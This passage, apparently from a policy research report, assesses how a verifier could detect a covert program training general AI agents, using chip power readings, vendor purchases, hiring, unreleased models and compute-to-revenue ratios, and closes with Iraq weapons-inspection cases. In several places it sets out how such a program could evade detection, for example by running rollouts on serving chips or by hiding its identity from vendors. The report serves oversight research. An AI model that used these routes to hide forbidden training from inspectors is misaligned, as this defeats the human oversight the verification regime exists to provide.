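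A verifier could instead detect training by looking for changes to a model's parameters in a chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method could be ready within three years. They consider numerical precision an unreliable sign of training, since developers sometimes train at low precision too. Monitoring memory might also identify the chips that generate rollouts, because their copy of the model changes after each update. A company that serves models also changes them, but probably much less often.

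Some companies use the same system for training and serving. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one inference system that handles customers' requests, internal use and rollouts for training. Gao and colleagues ran rollouts on chips that were serving another model at the same time, because serving chips have so much spare capacity. When they replayed a day of real traffic, the chips used only 19% of their computing power on average. Using the rest made training up to 3.3 times faster, and the service still met its response-time targets. A verifier would find it hard to classify one of those chips as training or serving, because it was doing both.

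### From a training alarm to a covert program

A verifier can get from these hardware ratios to a ratio for a covert program by again using s·t + f·(1 − t) as the probability of an alarm, where t is now the fraction of time a chip spends training. Rahman and Tajdari's results give a detection rate s of 0.989 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.0306.

The code model in *History Rhymes* suggests that t is at most 0.16 for a covert program that does only reinforcement learning, if rollouts take 84% of the time and look like inference to the detector. At t = 0.16, the probability of an alarm in a single reading is 0.989 × 0.16 + 0.0306 × 0.84, or about 0.18. For a covert program that trained conventionally all the time, it would be 0.99.

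The table compares both kinds of covert program with four lawful sites. The way each lawful site divides its time is only illustrative.

| What the lawful site does | Ratio of an alarm if the covert program trains conventionally | Ratio of an alarm if it does reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Serves finished models only | 32 | 6.0 |
| Half serving, half reinforcement learning | 9.2 | 1.7 |
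| Reinforcement learning only | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Half reinforcement learning, half conventional training | 1.7 | 0.31 |

At a site declared as serving only, an alarm is useful evidence even if the covert program does reinforcement learning. Repeated readings would strengthen that evidence, because in 1,000 readings the covert program would produce about 184 alarms and the lawful site about 31.

That advantage depends on the false-alarm rate holding for the site's own traffic. Suppose a tenth of the readings are of prefill, and the detector misclassifies all of it as training, as one of the classifiers in Kimpson's test did. The lawful site's false-alarm rate then rises from 3% to about 13%. If a covert program's rollouts contain the same share of prefill, the ratio for reinforcement learning falls from 6 to about 2. Taking more readings would not help, because the detector would misclassify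 prefill every time. The verifier would first have to measure the false-alarm rate on the kind of serving the site does.

Kimpson's own method is better suited to a serving-only site, because it checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was serving a small model or sitting idle, then built a detector that flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training and 0.6% of those in which the model was generating text. A flag was therefore about 170 times as likely during undeclared training as during text generation. When Kimpson ran the detector continuously, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among serving and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

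An alarm from this detector means only that the work does not match the declaration. A lawful company might try a new model before updating its paperwork. If lawful sites did undeclared work 1% of the time, and a covert program did it all the time, the ratio would fall from about 170 to 63. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation. Even if inspectors confirmed that the site was training a model, they would still have to find out whether the model was an agent.

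The declaration must also be complete. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all prefill work. When the references came from a few minutes of serving on one day, it flagged an average of 29% of the same work on other days. These experiments used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial site might serve dozens of much larger models, each with its own pattern.

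Neither approach helps much with a declared agentic product company, because an alarm for training reveals little that the company has not already declared. If the company and the covert program both use their chips only for reinforcement learning, an alarm is equally likely from either, so the ratio is exactly one. If the company also does conventional training, as Cursor did before it began reinforcement learning, an alarm is slight evidence that the chips do not belong to a covert program that does only reinforcement learning.

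Checking against a declaration has the same problem, because the company's reference recordings would have to include its lawful training. In Kimpson's experiments, once fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings used to build the detector, the detector no longer flagged any of a separate fine-tuning run. Kimpson studied this as a way for a dishonest operator to contaminate the reference recordings, but an honest company that trains models would produce the same result. The detector then could not distinguish the company's declared training from a forbidden project of the same kind.

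A verifier cannot tell from power readings whether a model is being trained to repair software for a coding product or to run a business without supervision. Monitoring the machines that host the practice environments would help distinguish agent training from training on math problems, but coding companies also run huge numbers of these machines.

### What satellite images add

Satellite images can help a verifier find a data center and estimate its size. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat, and that analysts can roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from its energy use. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. Two sites with similar buildings and cooling equipment will look much the same from above, whether they serve a chatbot, train a coding assistant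 or train a forbidden agent. The image therefore provides almost no evidence of a site's purpose, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

A satellite image is more informative when the verifier can compare it with a register of declared sites. A large data center missing from the register deserves a visit, although its owner may be doing lawful work unrelated to AI. A covert program that ran its rollouts on spare capacity at a declared serving site would not need a new building, so satellite images might show nothing unusual.

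## Observing the industry: what lawful agent developers buy

Unlike power readings, purchases of training environments can show what a model is learning to do, because each task describes a job. An organization that orders a simulated spreadsheet program and 300 accounting tasks presumably wants a model that can do accounting. Vendors also know who their customers are, and enough information about these sales is public for analysts to estimate how often lawful companies buy the same things.

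### The market for tasks, experts and recordings

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees came from frontier laboratories, newer developers and companies that build reinforcement-learning environments, and they gave fairly consistent prices even though most of this market is not public. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

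At these prices, a covert program could pass for an ordinary customer. Twenty copies of business applications would cost between $400,000 and $6 million, and 5,000 tasks between $1 million and $10 million. Spread over a year, the combined cost is roughly $350,000 to $4 million a quarter, in line with contracts vendors already sign with lawful developers. The program could also buy from stock to avoid revealing what it wants through custom orders.

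The largest lawful buyers' spending is harder to estimate. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only about a quarter of the $1 billion reported. With estimates this far apart, a verifier could not tell whether a $300 million order, though large, was outside the normal range for a lawful buyer.

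Agent developers buy expert work as well as environments. Mercor pays lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and judge models' answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, newer laboratories such as Reflection AI, and, according to its fundraising documents, the bank Citi. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says that its network has more than five million experts and that application companies and the Fortune 500 are also adopting its services. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also seeking Chinese model developers as customers. Paying professionals to teach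 their jobs to a model is now common enough that a general newspaper, The Star, ran a feature on it, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Some companies collect recordings of computer use from their own staff. Meta told US employees in April 2026 that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work applications. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, quotes a spokesperson saying that models need real examples of how people use computers. OpenAI had reportedly asked contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs.

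Barber and Denain also heard that developers were moving more of this work in-house to save on vendors' margins, use their own expertise and keep their training priorities confidential. A covert program has even more reason to keep its priorities confidential, so it may be slightly less likely than a lawful company to buy tasks from a vendor.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's published accounts show how much of this activity one coding product can generate. The company says it scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold from the first Composer to Composer 1.5. Composer 2 followed in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, both built on the open model Kimi K2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the May model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, with rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. By then, Cursor was also training a much larger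 model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

A training program of this kind uses up tasks quickly. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, reinforcement learning never uses the same prompt twice, and the model learns nothing from a task it solves on every attempt, so tasks stop being useful as it improves. Cursor makes many of the replacements itself. An agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the original tests grade the result. Cursor also trains on customers' reactions to suggested edits, which usually arrive within an hour and come at no extra cost. A vendor's accounts would not show the tasks Cursor makes or the reactions it collects.

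Cursor's sandboxes would be just as hard to interpret, because the platform that runs them also runs Cloud Agents, a product that lets customers' agents work on remote machines. AI Engineer (2025) describes Cursor building the product and the reinforcement-learning system side by side. During training, the model uses the same kinds of tools as in the product, supported by a separate copy of the servers that customers use. Someone counting virtual machines from outside would struggle to tell a training attempt from a customer's job.

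Cursor does have sales to match. SpaceX bought the company on August 14, 2026, and by the end of September Cursor had contributed $608 million in revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is nearly $13 million a day. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on November 30 but kept what made it popular, the software around the model.

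DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4, an openly published general-purpose model, on April 24. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, according to NVIDIA, compared with 1.04 trillion and 32 billion for Composer 2. DeepSeek trained the model's agent behavior in sandboxes on its DSec platform, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that one cluster runs hundreds of thousands of these sandboxes at once. Cursor's clusters run the same order of magnitude, and both platforms can run browsers and graphical desktops. A verifier could not tell from the size and type of the fleet which developer was making a coding specialist and which a general model.

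Lawful fleets also have no typical size. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's sandbox service, describes training jobs that request thousands at a time. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports creating just over 100,000 during all of training and evaluation, using a sandbox system from the company E2B. At 500 a second, one of Cursor's clusters could create that many in about three and a half minutes.

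### What the ordinary purchases are worth

Nobody has surveyed how many lawful agentic product companies make each of these purchases, so the percentages below are rough judgments from the evidence above. The last column gives the upper limit that the lawful percentage sets on the ratio.

| Signal | Covert program | Agentic product company | Likelihood ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
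| Buys environments or tasks from a vendor | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Pays outside experts to write or grade tasks | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Buys or makes recordings of computer use | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Can run thousands of sandboxes at once | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.1 |

Both kinds of organization need tasks, but secrecy gives a covert program more reason to make its own. A covert program would need experts from more professions than a coding company would, but every contractor could leak information, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. Recordings have the highest ratio because a general agent must handle many kinds of software, while a coding assistant can do most of its work with files and typed commands. Almost anyone who trains an agent by reinforcement learning needs a sandbox fleet.

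One decision to train an agent leads to all four signals, so they are not independent. Even if they were, their combined likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4, which would raise the probability of a covert program from one in 200 to about one in 150. Because they overlap, the true ratio is probably closer to one.

A large fleet of sandboxes would be odd at a firm that claims only to serve finished models. The verifier would still have to check whether the firm hosts agents for its customers, since that also takes a lot of sandboxes.

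### Narrower signals

A verifier can learn more from a company's purchases by comparing them with its declared business. The estimates in this table are less certain than the earlier ones because very few companies publish both what they buy and what they plan to do with it.

| Signal | Covert program | Agentic product company | Likelihood ratio | Lawful firm that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far more tasks than the declared product seems to need | 50% | 25% | 2 | Cursor |
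| Far more tasks than the declared chips could use | 20% | 3% | 7 | None known |
| Tasks in fields where the buyer has no product | 60% | 30% | 2 | Meta |
| Tasks that teach a model to do AI research | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | Cursor |
| Buyer's project hidden from the public | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | OpenAI |
| Buyer's identity hidden from the vendor | 30% | 3% | 10 | None known |

**Volume.** A company buys tasks for its next model, so its current sales are a poor guide to how many it needs. Cursor's 25-fold increase in tasks came between two models released about two months apart, and its sales cannot have grown nearly that fast. Heavy spending on reinforcement learning without a new base model is also normal. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months using only post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

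Comparing the number of tasks a company buys with its declared chips is more promising. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At that rate, a company that buys 100,000 tasks would need about $240 million of computing to train on them. If its declared chips could supply only a tenth of that, the verifier should ask what the other 90,000 tasks are for, since the company may be training on them in an undeclared cluster.

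There are innocent explanations too. Developers throw away faulty tasks, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that a great many environments on the market are useless. A company may also want the tasks for supervised training, in which the model copies a single good attempt, which takes much less computing than comparing dozens of attempts. Interviewees said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this method. Vendors do not always know which method a customer uses, so the verifier would have to ask the buyer. The test also misses any covert program that makes its own tasks or trains on declared chips, which is why the table gives this signal only a 20% chance of appearing.

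**Fields with no matching product.** A coding company that bought thousands of tasks in insurance and hotel booking might be building a general agent, or it might be developing its next product. Meta began recording its employees' computer use for agents it had not yet shipped. Cursor has said openly that it wants to go beyond coding. In a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company wanted new data to make its next model "more of a general model". Cursor's parent company, SpaceX, now offers Grok Bot for knowledge work, so tasks that once had no matching product at Cursor could now have one at SpaceX.

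The signal should become stronger the longer it lasts, because a lawful company eventually wants to sell something. Suppose that 30% of lawful companies have unmatched tasks at any given time, but only 5% still have no product for them two years later. If 50% of covert programs are in that position after two years, a covert program is 10 times as likely as a lawful company to be in it. These figures are invented, but a verifier could measure those for lawful companies by recording what the companies buy and later checking what they release.

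A ban would also change the ratio. The lawful frequencies here come from a market in which general agents are legal and general-purpose developers are the main customers. Under a ban, those developers would have less reason to buy tasks from dozens of unrelated professions. If the lawful share fell from 30% to 10% and the covert share stayed at 60%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 6. Mercor expects large companies and AI start-ups to bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028. A bank that orders banking tasks has an obvious use for them, so the signal would then be a buyer ordering a wide range of tasks outside its own business.

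**AI research.** Buying tasks that teach a model to do AI research is weak evidence of a covert program, though few purchases look more alarming, since such tasks could help a small team advance much faster than its size suggests. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for such tasks, including one based on training a small language model as fast as possible. AI researchers also use coding assistants, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that developers increasingly ask agents to monitor experiments and analyze data. A company that trained its assistant on this work would be preparing it for paying customers.

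Cursor goes further and automates its own research. Robinson said every member of its machine-learning team has a fleet of agents and can train models from Slack. Some researchers have their agents write difficult training problems or build new evaluations. A covert program would want to do this too, but Cursor described it publicly at a conference. Laboratories that know AI research well can also write these tasks themselves. A covert program staffed by AI researchers could do the same, so a verifier who watched only vendors would often miss it.

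Secrecy toward the public is normal in the AI industry. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to reveal a project in which people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. A code name or a confidentiality agreement therefore provides very little evidence that an agent program is covert.

It is more unusual for a buyer to hide its identity from the vendor itself. Barber and Denain report that vendors sometimes do not know how customers use an environment, which is different from not knowing who the customers are. Large contracts involve months of corrections to tasks and graders, which are awkward to arrange through a middleman. A lawful start-up might still use a middleman to hide a new product from a competitor that buys from the same vendor.

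The table's ratio of 10 depends heavily on how often lawful buyers do this. If 10% of them did instead of 3%, the ratio would drop to 3, and the share might be higher still among secretive laboratories working for confidential clients. A rule requiring vendors to tell the verifier, in confidence, who the final user of each large order is could make the signal more reliable. Lawful buyers would have little reason to refuse, since their secrets would still be kept from competitors, while a covert program would have to lie, make its own tasks or go without them.

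## Observing the industry: hiring, releases and compute without matching sales

A program that writes its own training tasks can avoid vendors, but it still needs researchers, chips and the money to pay for them. Outsiders can see part of this because companies advertise vacancies, researchers publish papers and change jobs, and company filings and the press cover the finances of large developers.

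### Job advertisements

Job advertisements for people to build AI agents are poor evidence of a covert program because so many lawful employers place them. Hatton and Lowney's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* counted more than 86,000 postings in 2025 that mentioned agentic AI skills. Fortune 1000 companies placed about 30% of them, which leaves some 60,000 from other employers. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that these skills appeared in 0.23% of all United States postings, up from 0.06% a year earlier.

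AI skills of any kind are far more common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found them in 13.2% of US job postings in the information sector and 5.3% in finance and insurance. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software development postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026.

Many of these jobs involve using AI rather than building it. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to find job postings for people who design, train or deploy AI systems. It found 331,445 such postings in the United States in 2025, and they estimate that about 519,000 people do this work. Their research center's older method, based on occupation alone, would have given nearly 28 million. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. A verifier who counts all "AI staff" could therefore be wrong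 by a factor of a thousand.

Job titles don't help much either. Hatton and Lowney found that titles rarely mention agent work, because companies give it to the kinds of engineers they already employ. A verifier would have to read the job descriptions.

These surveys do not count reinforcement learning separately, but large developers advertise for it openly. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) looked at vacancies in March 2026. Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds training environments and another that builds realistic settings for long agentic tasks. OpenAI was seeking researchers to develop training methods based on simulators and self-play. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found vacancies for work on coding or coding agents at five of the six Chinese companies it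 examined.

A covert program would probably avoid advertising for agent engineers, since job postings can reveal a project. Denain and Hutcheson inferred from 15 OpenAI postings that the company was probably developing a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. If 90% of agentic product companies advertise for agent engineers and only 30% of covert programs do, an advertisement has a likelihood ratio of 0.33, which makes it mild evidence of legitimate product work.

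A large research staff with nobody to sell its work seems a more promising signal. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and 28% of OpenAI's, while research made up 12% and 7%. But DeepSeek, backed by the investment firm High-Flyer, had one sales vacancy out of 47. Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models, and Wu and colleagues suggest that ByteDance and Alibaba may do the same for their research teams. A company may also keep a product secret until launch so that competitors cannot copy it. Vacancies are also an imperfect guide to staff, because a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

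### Specialists who leave public view

A program that does not advertise jobs has to recruit through personal contacts. Outsiders might then notice that several well-known specialists stopped publishing at about the same time. Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections, and that a verifier could do the same with AI research. There are few enough relevant researchers for a verifier to follow many of them by name.

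It means little when one researcher stops publishing, because people do so when they become managers, retire or join a company that keeps its methods secret. It is more unusual for a group to stop publishing, but the best-documented recent example is lawful. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI. By late August 2026 SSI had still published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

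However, everyone knew where these people had gone. A stronger signal would be a group of specialists with complementary skills whose employer nobody can identify. The usual trade-secret explanation is that they work for an unannounced start-up. That becomes less likely with time, because a start-up normally has to attract investors, staff and customers, which is hard to do for years without a name.

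A ban would make specialists' silence much less informative. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once such research became illegal. Most specialists would then stop publishing on it because they were obeying the law. If 90% of law-abiding specialists and everyone in a covert program stopped publishing, silence would be only about 1.1 times as likely from someone in the program as from a law-abiding specialist. The verifier would therefore need to know where the specialists now worked.

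Security clearances are also an ambiguous signal. A state running a covert program would probably require them for its researchers, but lawful developers also work for governments. Denain and Hutcheson found ten government sales vacancies at OpenAI and ten at Anthropic, including one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic for national security customers. Researchers who adapt a model for classified work may need clearance, and a company might prefer cleared staff just to protect its trade secrets from spies.

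Researchers with security clearances would be harder to explain at an organization with no declared government customer, but the customer might be a defense agency that keeps its lawful contracts secret. The signal would also be absent if a state program moved people from existing classified jobs without advertising.

### Fewer people to notice

All the hiring signals will weaken as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that, as of October 2026, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This spending shows how quickly researchers are taking up these tools, though not how much useful work the tools do.

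Suppose a program once needed 200 specialists and now needs 20. The 519,000 people in the US estimate could form about 2,600 teams of 200 or 26,000 teams of 20. The verifier then has ten times as many possible teams to consider, and each real program has fewer people whose absence might be noticed, or who might answer questions honestly or blow the whistle.

Small lawful teams are also becoming more productive or better funded, so a large budget per person is not very suspicious. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. SSI had 33 people listed on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), and had raised $7 billion. That is more than $200 million per listed person, although some employees may not use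 LinkedIn.

Research agents need computing power, which a verifier can measure more easily than talent. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on ordinary computers, so a verifier could lose track of them too.

### Large effort, no release

SSI has openly spent heavily on AI and released nothing since it began, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a program is covert, though it seems suspicious. Fortune (2025) reported that SSI's website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company has no revenue and, according to 智东西, no plans to sell AI products in the near future.

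SSI is nevertheless growing fast. In July 2026 it announced an investment from NVIDIA and a plan to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. According to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the new capacity will come from NVIDIA's latest chips. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) and 机器之心 reported signs that a first model might be close. 机器之心 cited an SSI investor who had boasted of access to an important new model without naming its developer. As of early December, SSI does not appear to have released a model.

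An analyst who ranked companies by signs of a covert program might put SSI near the top. It has prominent specialists who left public view, a research staff with no product on sale, rapidly growing compute and no published results. All of this is lawful under current rules. SSI keeps its methods secret, but it has told the public who runs it, what it wants to build and where much of its money and hardware comes from.

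A ban on superintelligence would forbid SSI's goal, but the company is still useful for calibration because it shows that investors will support a laboratory for more than two years without a product. After a ban, they would probably do the same for some laboratories doing permitted research.

Companies that sell models also keep stronger ones unreleased. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a safety pause is more likely when a model is very capable, so the unreleased models that would most alarm a verifier are also the weakest evidence of a covert program.

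*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) explains that developers may use such models internally before releasing them or instead of releasing them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Outsiders could not use the model, but they knew it existed and could inspect its work.

The law does not always require developers to declare unreleased models. Bello notes that China's final 2023 rules on generative AI exempted unreleased systems, which the draft had covered. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A verifier could learn more if developers had to register their most capable models before release, because an unregistered one would then be evidence of a violation.

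A verifier would still need some way to notice an unregistered model. The model's output might reveal it. If an organization suddenly produced far more code or research than its staff and declared models could explain, that would justify a visit. Scher's list of possible checks includes tests for unexplained gains in capability, but these apply to organizations that have already declared themselves. A covert program could avoid notice by keeping its model's work private.

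### Compute compared with revenue

Lawful developers divide their computing between serving customers and research, which includes training new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on other research and $1.8 billion on serving customers in 2024, so research took about 69%. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic's research share that year was about 60% ($4.1 billion of $6.8 billion), based on press reports that Epoch AI collected near the end of the year.

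Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the released models, accounted for only a small part of research spending at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, some of which fail or leave chips idle between jobs. A verifier who added up the computing needed for a company's released models would therefore leave a large amount unexplained, even if the company were honest.

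Comparing all compute spending with revenue is simpler. For OpenAI, the table uses Stanford HAI's compute figure and the revenue from the company's 2025 accounts, as *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) relays it from press reports. For Anthropic's latest quarter, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of spending on compute and infrastructure and the revenue in the company's securities filing of November 2, 2026.

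| Developer and period | Compute spending | Revenue | Spending ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | $17 billion | 0.6 |
| SSI, July 2026 | Not public | None | No upper limit |

Anthropic's ratio of computing to sales fell by more than half within a year because its sales grew even faster than its computing. A threshold based on 2025 figures would already need revising. Analysts can also reasonably disagree about which chips to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for some customers and share the revenue, and the developers may not control the chips used for this.

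These figures still suggest where a gap between compute spending and sales might begin to matter. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving its models for each dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, a firm with $100 million in revenue that only served models would spend about $60 million on compute. If it also used 69% of its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would spend about $193 million in total.

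If a firm claims only to serve models but spends more on compute than it earns in revenue, it might be training models, though it might also be selling below cost or preparing for new customers. For an established product company, the gap probably means little until compute spending reaches two or three times revenue. A young company could stay above that level for years while it develops its first product. These thresholds are also based on only two very large developers.

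A larger gap between AI resources and sales strengthens the evidence only up to a point. If 10% of lawful organizations with substantial AI resources have no revenue, they will exceed any threshold the verifier chooses, so the likelihood ratio cannot be higher than 10.

The verifier can overcome this limit by comparing compute with all the money an organization has declared, including investment, loans and support from a parent company. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, but it had investors. SSI has no revenue, but it had raised $7 billion even before the NVIDIA deal. An organization running $400 million worth of computing on $100 million in total declared funding would be much harder to explain. It might have received chips or cloud credits instead of cash, or its latest funding might not be public yet, so the verifier should check for these first. The test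 would miss a government that disguised its support as ordinary investment.

### Secrecy and agent development

Some of these signals show that an organization is secretive and others that it builds agents, but many lawful organizations are secretive or build agents. The percentages below are rough judgments. Those for covert programs allow for the possibility that a company with ordinary products and sales is hiding the program.

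| Signal | Covert program | Product company | Secretive laboratory | Ratio against product company | Ratio against secretive laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs rollouts on a large scale | 90% | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Advertises for agent engineers | 30% | 90% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Has a stronger model than it sells | 80% | 70% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Mostly research staff, no stated product | 50% | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.63 |
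| Nothing released after two years | 50% | 5% | 60% | 10 | 0.83 |
| Compute costs over ten times revenue | 50% | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.63 |
| Cleared researchers, no declared government customer | 20% | 2% | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Specialists whose employer nobody can identify | 40% | 2% | 10% | 20 | 4 |
| Compute that declared money cannot pay for | 30% | 2% | 3% | 15 | 10 |

Running rollouts and advertising for agent engineers are signs of agent development, so they don't incriminate a product company. A lack of products, releases or revenue suggests secrecy or long-term research. This makes a product company unlikely, but it also slightly favors a secretive laboratory over a covert program, because some covert programs would run a real business as cover.

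Combining the two kinds of signal helps rule out product companies but does little to distinguish covert programs from secretive laboratories. Suppose an organization runs rollouts on a large scale but has released nothing after two years. If the two signals are independent within each group, 45% of covert programs would show both, compared with 4.5% of product companies and 36% of secretive laboratories. A covert program would therefore be only 1.25 times as likely as a secretive laboratory to show both. If there are nine product companies for every secretive laboratory, nearly half of the lawful organizations that show both signals would be secretive laboratories.

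Evidence that an organization is hiding its staff or money might distinguish a covert program from these laboratories, since a lawful laboratory can keep its research private without hiding either. More evidence of general secrecy would not help. A lawful laboratory can also show its private research to someone it trusts. According to 智东西, NVIDIA agreed to its deal with SSI only after closely examining the company's highly confidential research, though an investor's review is friendlier than an inspection.

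## Case reports from weapons inspection: the aluminum tubes and the growth media

No covert agent program has been confirmed, so a verifier can study weapons inspection instead. Inspectors have long dealt with purchases that could serve either a forbidden program or an ordinary one, and in some cases investigators later learned the real purpose. Two of the best documented cases come from Iraq. American analysts took an order for aluminum tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons program, but Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. Iraq also described a huge shipment of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, as hospital supplies, but it had a secret biological weapons program.

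### An order for 60,000 tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a hard aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. The order specified tubes 900 mm long and 81 mm in outer diameter, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Tubes like these can serve as the bodies of small rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing them for either purpose, but the rockets were conventional weapons that Iraq had already declared to inspectors.

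The agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the CIA wrote on April 10, 2001 that they had little use except in uranium enrichment. The next day the Department of Energy, which has the government's main expertise on nuclear matters, judged another use more likely. By May 9 the department had found one: Iraq had earlier bought similar tubes for the Nasser 81, a rocket it fired from multiple launchers.

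The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center sided with the CIA. The Center's specialists on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sided with the Department of Energy. In a joint estimate in October 2002, most American agencies called the tubes compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Albright (2003) recalls in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* that President George W. Bush and senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge parts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, they also played down the dissenting views.

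The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for centrifuges and concluded that rocket production best explained the order. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential commission's 2005 report, called the tubes "a precise fit" for Iraq's rockets. Both inquiries concluded that the agencies could have known this before the war.

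### What each feature was worth

The table gives rough judgments of how probable each feature was under the two explanations. A ratio below one favors the rocket explanation. The judgments were made with hindsight, which may bias them toward rockets.

| Feature | If for centrifuges | If for rockets | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase through front companies | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Price of up to $17.50 a tube | 80% | 90% | 0.89 |
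| Tolerances tight for a rocket but loose for a rotor | 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 7075-T6 alloy | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
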